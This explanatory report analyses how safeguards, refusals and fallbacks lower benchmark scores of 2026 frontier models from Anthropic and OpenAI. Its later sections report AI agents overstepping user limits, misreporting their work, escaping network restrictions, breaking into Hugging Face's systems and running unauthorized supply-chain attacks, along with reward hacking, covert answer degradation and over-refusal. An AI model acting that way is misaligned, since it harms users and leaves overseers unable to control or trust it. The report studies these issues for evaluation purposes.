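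### Tests that evaluators could not run

Some scores are missing because of a safety measure that doesn't affect the model's answers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train on the data and to log any access by its staff. Despite these promises, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 unless it could do so without handing over its private test questions. The value of that test set depends on keeping the questions secret.

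ARC Prize seems to have objected to the terms and not to Anthropic's models in general, since its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) has verified scores for that model from 24 July. According to a later headline in The Decoder, Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, so somebody appears to have eventually tested Fable 5 on it. Other owners of private tests were less strict. Guanghan Ning ran Fable 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where it was statistically tied with Opus 5. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize wasn't alone in withholding its questions. This is a problem because models are less likely to have seen the answers to private tests in training than the answers to public ones.

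Refusals can also stop a test completely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, couldn't finish a cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks. The article puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in these fields, but its cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 can't be based on a complete run by SaferAI.

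Anthropic did not have this problem and reported 73.1% for Opus 4.7 on CyberGym. A developer can switch off its own classifiers, but outside evaluators need special access to do so. As a result, most of the scores without safeguards in this domain, where the safety tax should be largest, come from the company that sells the model.

### A hidden safeguard and a stricter one

All three scoring rules require the evaluator to know which tasks the safeguards affected. This wasn't always possible at launch. When Fable 5 detected work on frontier AI development, it gave a deliberately weakened answer rather than refusing or falling back, and it didn't tell the user.

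The original wording of the system card, quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, names three ways of doing this:

- prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves

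Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

On a test of AI development, the hidden safeguard would have made the strict, blended and solo scores identical. The evaluator would have seen no flagged tasks, so f would have been zero, and the weakened answers would have counted as the model's own. The safeguard was so narrow that it probably made no difference to the launch-day scores from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. It could have mattered on a test like Vals AI's RSI Index, a set of five tasks in autonomous research on language models. Fable 5.1 came first on that test in September with 35.0%, long after Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard.

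*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics of the covert limits included open-source researchers as well as people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the approach "secret sabotage". The criticism led Anthropic to apologize within two days of the launch and announce that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead.

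Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. A hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces this explanation and the company's admission that it had made the wrong trade-off. If the explanation is right, the visible version may well block more harmless requests than the hidden one did, so the safety tax may have gone up when it became measurable.

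Anthropic also tightened the cyber safeguards, adding a new classifier when Fable 5 returned in July after the government's restrictions. Mercor, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, ran Fable 5 on its programming benchmark APEX-SWE in June and again after the model's return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the second score as 54.8%, about 10 points lower than in June.

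Nearly all of the loss was in the half of the benchmark that involves finding faults from the records of a running system, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On the other half, which involves connecting software systems, it fell from 61.3% to 59.3%. Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier, which flags harmless programming and debugging requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8. On Mercor's test of professional office work, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

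This is a rare before-and-after measurement of a single safeguard by an outsider. The measurement is imperfect because Mercor doesn't give the fallback rates and Anthropic may have changed other things during the break. But if the classifier is responsible, it removed more than half of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, which scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE. Fable 5 scores from June may therefore not apply to the model people could use in July. Anthropic's own scores, including the gaps of less than a point on ordinary programming tests, date from before the change.

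## Claude Opus 5: a released model that catches up in general but not in cyber

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 to the public on 24 July 2026, about six weeks after Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It is a separate model, not a guarded copy of Mythos 5, and costs half as much per token. It matches or beats both earlier models on most general benchmarks. It still trails in cybersecurity, mainly at turning a flaw into a working attack.

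### What Anthropic left out of the training

In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided training" the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The system card says a little more weakly that Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on such tasks, and that any cyber skill probably comes from general improvement. Both describe a milder measure than the attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills, since a model that isn't trained on cyber tasks can still pick up cyber skills from ordinary programming. Neither the launch post nor the card's section on biological risk mentions a similar omission for biology.

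The omission can explain Opus 5's cyber gap only if Mythos 5 got such training, and Anthropic doesn't say in the card's cyber section whether it did. In April the company attributed Mythos Preview's cyber skill to its broader skill with code. If the same is true of Mythos 5, neither model had special training and the gap has some other cause.

The blogger thezvi suspects that model size is part of the reason Opus 5 hasn't caught up in cyber, because a bigger model seems to gain more on the most complex and dangerous tasks than on everyday ones. This is an inference, since Anthropic hasn't published the size of Opus 5 or Fable 5. It is consistent with Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), which found that Opus 5 has less factual knowledge than Fable 5, as Artificial Analysis expected from the models' size classes.

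Anthropic avoided cyber training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the skill still grew. Full exploits in the Firefox test rose from 22 to 131 out of 250 attempts. thezvi expects the approach to delay cyber capabilities for only a short time.

### General and biology scores

Opus 5 scores 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Fable 5, with fallback, scores 60, which Artificial Analysis calls effectively tied. These scores aren't comparable with Fable 5's 64.9 in June because the index now combines nine tests instead of ten. Epoch AI's index puts Fable 5 ahead, at 161 to Opus 5's 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

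The summary table in the Opus 5 card gives Fable 5 scores in 13 rows. Opus 5 is ahead in nine and less than a point behind in the other four. The comparison favors Opus 5 because Fable 5's safeguards lower its scores. On FrontierBench, a harder successor to Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's own run gave Opus 5 44.4% and Fable 5 33.7%. Fable 5's safeguards redirected 26% of the trials to Opus 4.8, which scores 18.7% on its own. If those trials were typical, Fable 5 scored about 39% on the rest, so roughly half of Opus 5's lead comes from Fable 5's safeguards. Opus 5's own classifiers affected only 4% of trials.

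Mythos 5 is the fairer comparison. The next table uses Opus 4.8 as the predecessor when calculating the share of gain kept. The last four rows give cyber scores for models with their safeguards off.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Observed gap | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 | −0.5 | 107% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 1.1 | 90% |
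| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | 59.0 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 2.7 | 71% |
| BenchCAD (tools) | 67.8 | 82.1 | 52.1 | −14.3 | 191% |
| BioMysteryBench, harder set | 46.5 | 49.4 | 42.4 | −2.9 | 171% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 66.7 | 61.1 | 59.6 | 5.6 | 21% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 80.0 | 79.4 | 61.5 | 0.6 | 97% |
| ExploitBench | 78 | 70 | 40 | 8 | 79% |
| CyScenarioBench | 47.0 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 13.3 | 41% |
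| Firefox, full exploit | 88.4 | 52.4 | 8.8 | 36.0 | 55% |

In BenchCAD, a model writes code that rebuilds a machine part from pictures, and the score is how much the rebuilt shape overlaps with the original. The BioMysteryBench scores differ slightly from those in June because Anthropic has removed nine problems.

Opus 5 beats Mythos 5 on eight of the card's nine life-science scores, all except a test of finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols. Anthropic still judges Mythos 5 stronger at dangerous biology, largely because of a small trial of long, unsupervised work. The task was to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project and design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort levels. It gave up on telling the two proteins apart in one attempt and produced 17 unranked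 designs, while in the other it produced nothing and stopped responding for the last eight hours. It got stuck checking its own work both times.

One run against two is thin evidence, and it is part of Anthropic's case for giving Opus 5 much lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5, a decision that matters a lot to biologists. thezvi isn't convinced either, and points out that a competent user wouldn't let a model idle for eight hours.

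The decision also changed Fable 5's safety tax. Biology requests that Fable 5 blocks now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. On a test like BioMysteryBench, where Opus 5 outscores Mythos 5, the fallback could raise Fable 5's score, as long as the handover doesn't lower it.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

On the cyber benchmarks, Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is well behind at exploiting them. On OSS-Fuzz, it caused a crash in 79.4% of the targets, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5, but took full control of only 4 programs, compared with 13. In the Firefox test, it made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts, compared with 90.0% for Mythos 5, and the 36-point gap appears only for complete exploits. On ExploitBench, it achieved 99 complete exploits, compared with 132 for Mythos 5.

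(One figure in the OSS-Fuzz row is uncertain. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8's crash rate as 61.5% in June and 38.5% in July. The two add up to 100, so one of them is probably the share of targets without a crash. Opus 5 keeps nearly all of the gain in either case.)

These scores describe what the model can do, which isn't what the public gets. Opus 5's classifiers block exploit development, and flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps. If they fire on every attempt at the Firefox test, the gap for an ordinary user splits into two parts:

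88.4 − 8.8 = (88.4 − 52.4) + (52.4 − 8.8)

The first part, 36.0 points, is the difference between the models, including any effect of the missing cyber training. The second, 43.6 points, is the safety tax from the classifiers. This tax could be larger, since the 8.8% is for Opus 4.8 without its own safeguards.

The tax should be much smaller for finding flaws. Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards block, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic expects Opus 5's classifiers to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

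### What a zero or negative gap means

Safety measures may have lowered Opus 5's score even where the observed gap is zero. Opus 5 came out later than Mythos 5 and had newer training, which can make up for points lost to safety. On the OSS-Fuzz crash rate, for example, the gap is 0.6 points. If Opus 5 would have reached 85% with cyber training, a figure chosen only for illustration, the safety tax would be 5.6 points. The other differences between the models would contribute −5.0 points, leaving the observed gap of 0.6.

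A negative gap means the released model scores higher than the withheld one. BenchCAD's gap of −14.3 almost certainly reflects progress rather than a benefit of safety measures, since none of Anthropic's safety measures involve drawing machine parts.

Which model scores higher can also depend on how the test is scored. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks, Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 73.4 to 70.3, but it trails 59.8 to 66.0 after a correction that penalizes long answers.

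### The gap as a delay

When a newer model can overtake a withheld one, a gap in points soon goes out of date. It is often more useful to ask how long the public had to wait for the same score:

delay = release date of the first public model to match the score − date on which the withheld model was announced

The next table shows this for Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, and includes only Anthropic's models. The cyber score for Opus 5 was again measured without safeguards.

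| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | First public model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9 | Fable 5 (95), 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (tools) | 64.7 | Opus 5 (64.7), 24 July | 15 weeks |
| Firefox, full exploit | 72.4 | not Opus 5 (52.4), 24 July | more than 15 weeks |

For Mythos 5, the wait on SWE-bench Verified was only six weeks, from 9 June until Opus 5 scored 96.0.

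A small difference in score can change the measured delay a lot. Fable 5 scored 63.9 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and one more point would have cut the delay on that benchmark from 15 weeks to nine. The delay depends on Anthropic's release schedule as well as its research, because new scores appear only when it releases a model. It also depends on the chosen starting date, and counting from the start of Anthropic's internal use in February adds six weeks to every row.

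The delay isn't a safety tax either, because it depends on decisions about release.

Another cyber test shows a shorter delay than the Firefox test. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did so in 8 of 10. With so few attempts the difference could be chance, but Opus 5 had at least caught up within 15 weeks. On the institute's simulated industrial control system, however, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and no other model has succeeded, including Mythos 5. A public model's failure to catch up on a cyber test therefore isn't always the result of holding back its capabilities.

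### Cost per task

Buyers can also accept a lower score for a lower price. Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, half of Fable 5's price. The saving per task is smaller because Opus 5 tends to use more tokens. On Artificial Analysis's index, Opus 5 cost an average of $2.03 per task, 26% less than Fable 5's $2.75. If the two models use a similar mix of tokens, Opus 5 uses about one and a half times as many as Fable 5.

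The saving varies a lot between tests. On CursorBench, a programming test, Opus 5 scores 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scores 70.5% at $17.32, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 scores half a point lower but saves about $9 per task, enough to pay for a second attempt. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, The Decoder reports that Opus 5 at maximum effort scores higher than Fable 5 and costs $17.79 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5. At high effort, Opus 5 costs $10.41 and still beats Fable 5.

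Comparing models at maximum effort can exaggerate the price of a good score and can also understate a model's best score. On Vals AI's Vibe Code Bench, Opus 5 got 89.8% at high effort and 88.4% at maximum.

Paying to run Opus 5, the cheaper model, for longer doesn't seem to close its cyber gap with Mythos 5. ExploitGym has 869 known vulnerabilities that a model must turn into working exploits. With two hours per task, Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5, but with six hours it falls further behind, apparently because Mythos 5 makes better use of the extra time.

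### Opus 5.5 and later releases

The delay in general work kept shrinking. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work. This is weaker evidence than the rows above because it is the company's summary rather than a score on one benchmark.

The price gap may have widened at the same time. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that Fable 5.1 costs 25% less than Fable 5. Applying these reductions to the July costs per task gives about $1.22 for Opus 5.5 and $2.06 for Fable 5.1, which would make Opus 41% cheaper than Fable, up from 26%. The 40% and 25% figures are for typical workloads, and benchmark tasks may not be typical.

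The cheaper Sonnet line has also reached this level on some work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, reports that Sonnet 5.5 beat Anthropic's flagship on a programming test in late September. Sonnet 5.5 was also the first Sonnet with cyber safeguards, so the classifiers' safety tax now affects people who buy a cheaper model.

The Mythos models keep improving at cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber test that Anthropic reported in September. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) compares it directly with Opus 5.5. On a set of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, a gap of 8.3 points or about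 150 vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 missed 1.8 times as many as Mythos 5.2. The test measures the ability to find flaws, where Opus 5 had almost caught up with Mythos 5. But the test is new, so it can't show whether the gap has widened since July.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its guarded version, Fable 5.2, on the same day, so the public no longer had to wait for Opus to catch up for general work. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming test FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In early use, its safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. When they block a cyber request, the answer still comes from Opus 4.8, which was more than five months old when Fable 5.2 was released.

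## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models: a restricted feature, a shelved model and its successor

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it limited the model's strongest cyber functions to selected testers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had overstepped its instructions and misreported its work in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, and the public was using it by early December.

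### The restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

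The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that the public version can review code for security problems but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code showing that a flaw can be used in an attack. OpenAI planned to give the advanced functions first to a small group of testers, and then to defenders with access to Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for trusted security users. Some restrictions come from classifiers, like Fable 5's, but OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

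The cyber scores OpenAI published before the launch are for the Daybreak Blue configuration, which most people can't use. On ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. If the public version refuses every task, it scores zero and the safety tax is 100 points. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 kept the implied tax on the same test to about 38 points.

The 100% on ExploitBench probably overstates what the model can do with unfamiliar flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the benchmark's flaws in training, so it built an internal test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff of 30 April. On what seems to be the same test, GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The safety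 tax on that test can't be more than 31.5 points. Memorization may not explain the whole difference from 100%, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and the 31.5% counts only complete successes.

A second safeguard could lower scores outside cybersecurity. OpenAI runs a monitor that stops GPT-6 Astra when it seems to be doing something the user hasn't authorized. The company warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, so an evaluator would record a failure. For example, if the monitor stopped 5% of tasks and the model would have passed 60% of those, the score would fall by 3 percentage points. OpenAI said it expected more friction at launch than it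 ultimately wanted, but gave no interruption rate.

In November OpenAI trained a separate model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities and help fix them. At first, only selected customers in Daybreak Red, a more permissive tier, could use it. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

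OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that GPT-6 Astra doesn't refuse. So the gap between them has at least two causes, refusals and extra training. The part caused by refusals is a safety tax. Extra training adds to that tax only if OpenAI left it out of the public model for safety, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, and not because only a specialist product needs it.

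### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than earlier models in describing what it had and hadn't done.

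Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards.

The decision came during a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents. In one of them, on 20 September, an agent got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this was a different model.

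Neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published benchmark scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the claim that it was more capable rests on what OpenAI told the press. An observed gap can't be calculated without scores. Each of the four measures used for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 needs at least one score for the withheld model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at its DevDay conference in San Francisco the day after the news broke, but it can't substitute for the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Sol is OpenAI's lighter, cheaper line. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, but thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes substantial differences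 on several other tests. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, we can't tell how far ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol it was.

### What the other models' scores can bound

GPT-6 Astra was the strongest Astra model the public could use while GPT-6.1 Astra was unreleased. No model can score above 100%, so GPT-6 Astra's scores limit how far ahead GPT-6.1 Astra could have been. In the next table, the first two rows use scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the rest use scores from The Indian Express.

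| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Largest possible lead for GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98 | 2 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6 | 27.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 42.1 |

(FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and OSWorld 2.0 is a newer version of the test of operating a desktop computer.)

These limits are tight only where scores are already close to 100%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the limit allows a lead of 42 points, about twice the 20.6 points by which GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the tight limits depend on the harness. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing long contexts. On ARC Prize's standard harness, the same model scored 62.7%, which would leave room for a lead of 37.3 points.

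GPT-6.2 Astra might seem to offer a better bound. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives its gains over GPT-6 Astra on three tests:

- 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost
- 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests scientific work in a terminal, also at less than a third of the cost
- 6.2 points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of long professional projects, with 22% fewer output tokens

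It is tempting to assume that GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored somewhere between the two. If so, its lead over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam was between 0 and 5.2 points. But the numbers don't require this. The gain from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 is the sum of three unknowns:

gain = progress up to 6.1 + later progress − cost of correcting the model's conduct

We can't tell from the published gains whether the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, scored higher than its successor. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra scored 9 points above GPT-6 Astra, correcting it lowered the score by 3.8 points, and nothing else changed. The successor would then score 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, and the shelved model would have beaten it. The successor's gain would also be 5.2 points if GPT-6.1 Astra gained 3 points, the correction had no effect on the score, and later work added 2.2 points, but then the shelved model would have scored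 lower than the successor.

The results do show that any loss from the correction was smaller than the progress made on these three tests since September. The wait was also short. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release in October. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as good as the shelved model, which seems likely on most work, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed users' access to its capabilities by that long.

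### Why conduct is harder to isolate than a capability

Switching a classifier on and off gives a nearly matched pair, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behaviour on ordinary tasks, so it had no separate part to switch off. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, look for the root cause, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour.

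That training adjusts the weights that the model also uses to write code or analyse data, so it can raise or lower any score. OpenAI also made improvements unrelated to safety before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, such as training it to produce better slides and spreadsheets. Even if scores for GPT-6.1 Astra were published, the difference between the two models' scores would reflect all of these changes, as well as the other usual causes, such as differences in effort level and harness.

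Jain expects a trade-off, and in Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) she describes the difficulty as finding the line between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". OpenAI calls a model lazy when it stops before finishing a task. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this. The same persistence may have made it both finish more tasks and overstep its authority more often. If so, training against one fault could easily bring back the other.

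How much a correction lowers a benchmark score would also depend on whether anyone is there to answer the model's questions. For example, a task might need a program that isn't installed. An overreaching model downloads it and finishes. A corrected model asks for permission first, and on most automated benchmarks nobody replies, so it fails. If it stopped to ask on 8% of tasks and would otherwise have passed half of those, its score would drop by 4 points. A user working alongside the model would lose only the time it takes to type "yes", but one who left it to work overnight would come back to unfinished tasks.

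Correcting dishonest reports should lower benchmark scores less. When a script checks only whether a program runs, the score is the same whether the model's closing message is honest or misleading. But when a person or another model grades written work, a report that leaves out what went wrong might score higher than one that includes it.

### More skill and less access in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI doesn't claim to have solved the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. In the parts of the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI is still investigating why. Misleading reports were one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, so the correction seems incomplete, and we can't tell from GPT-6.2's scores how much a complete correction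 would lower them.

The clearest sign of a safety tax is in cybersecurity. On the internal test with flaws from June to August, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 50.5% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In response, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions. Infobae reports that the company concedes the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals only to a smaller group approved for Daybreak Red.

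So the model's skill apparently rose by 22 points while its usefulness to the public fell. The tighter restrictions can explain that fall more easily than a lack of skill can. OpenAI reports the fall but doesn't say how large it was.

A safety tax can grow without any user noticing. If both public versions refuse every exploit task, both score zero on this test, even though the tax rises from 31.5 points to 53.5.

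Outside testers disagree somewhat about how much the skill has grown. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but none of the models it tested solved the 15 hardest challenges. thezvi reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

The UK AI Security Institute got a clearer result, but only on cost. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models have a 100% success rate, so a table of scores would not show the 61% drop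 in cost.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the institute used models without the public versions' cyber safeguards, so that test doesn't show what people can do with those versions. The test was also easier than intended because a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had planned, though it gave them no login credentials.

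Outside cybersecurity, the safeguards seem to have only a small downside. In late November, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. According to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the model refused legitimate requests slightly more often than before in tests with difficult prompts. Making a model safer doesn't always increase such refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

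### Lower scores without lower ability

Correcting a model's behavior can lower its score even if the model is as capable as before, because the old score may have included points gained by cheating. A model cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets points without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the grading program.

Let h be the percentage of tasks a model solves honestly and x the percentage it passes by cheating. Suppose safety training then stops the cheating and changes nothing else. The model now honestly solves a fraction q of the tasks it used to cheat on.

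score before = h + x

score after = h + qx

false tax = (1 − q) × x

If the model solved 60% of tasks honestly, cheated on 12% and can solve a quarter of those properly, its score falls from 72% to 63% when it can no longer cheat. Under the usual formula, the safety tax would be 9 points, although the model has lost only the ability to cheat. A fair comparison requires subtracting the cheated passes from the first score.

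OpenAI's tests suggest that this could matter for the Astra models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that benchmark and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that were unrelated to the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none, though Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In a similar evaluation, GPT-6 Cyber avoided an out-of-scope target in 99.93% of tests, despite its extra training in hacking.

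The 56% measures attempts, so it can't be converted into points on a benchmark. OpenAI also ran the test in a simulated environment without its production safeguards. Six days after the launch, it added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Still, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

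The UK AI Security Institute, however, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software it relies on. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of simulated runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-6 Astra evidently still overstepped its limits in some settings, so passing OpenAI's honeypot test doesn't establish that its benchmark scores are free of cheating.

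METR has published the largest effect of cheating on a score. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours when it counted cheated runs as failures to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Suppose a later model never cheats and has a horizon of 20 hours. That is 77% longer than the lowest estimate of 11.3 hours, but measured against the highest, 270 hours, it would look as if safety training had cut the horizon by 93%. METR doesn't consider its June figures robust, and it calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. The range is still a good reason to check how a developer treated cheating before attributing a drop in a score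 to safety measures.

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to cheat rarely. Gray Swan, an AI security company, lists the model's reward-hacking rate as 0.8% in its public tracker. If the rate were the same on Agents' Last Exam, cheating could account for at most 0.8 points of the model's score there. The false tax also depends on how often the earlier model cheated on the same test. GPT-6.1 Astra's cheating rate on that test is unknown, as are its scores.

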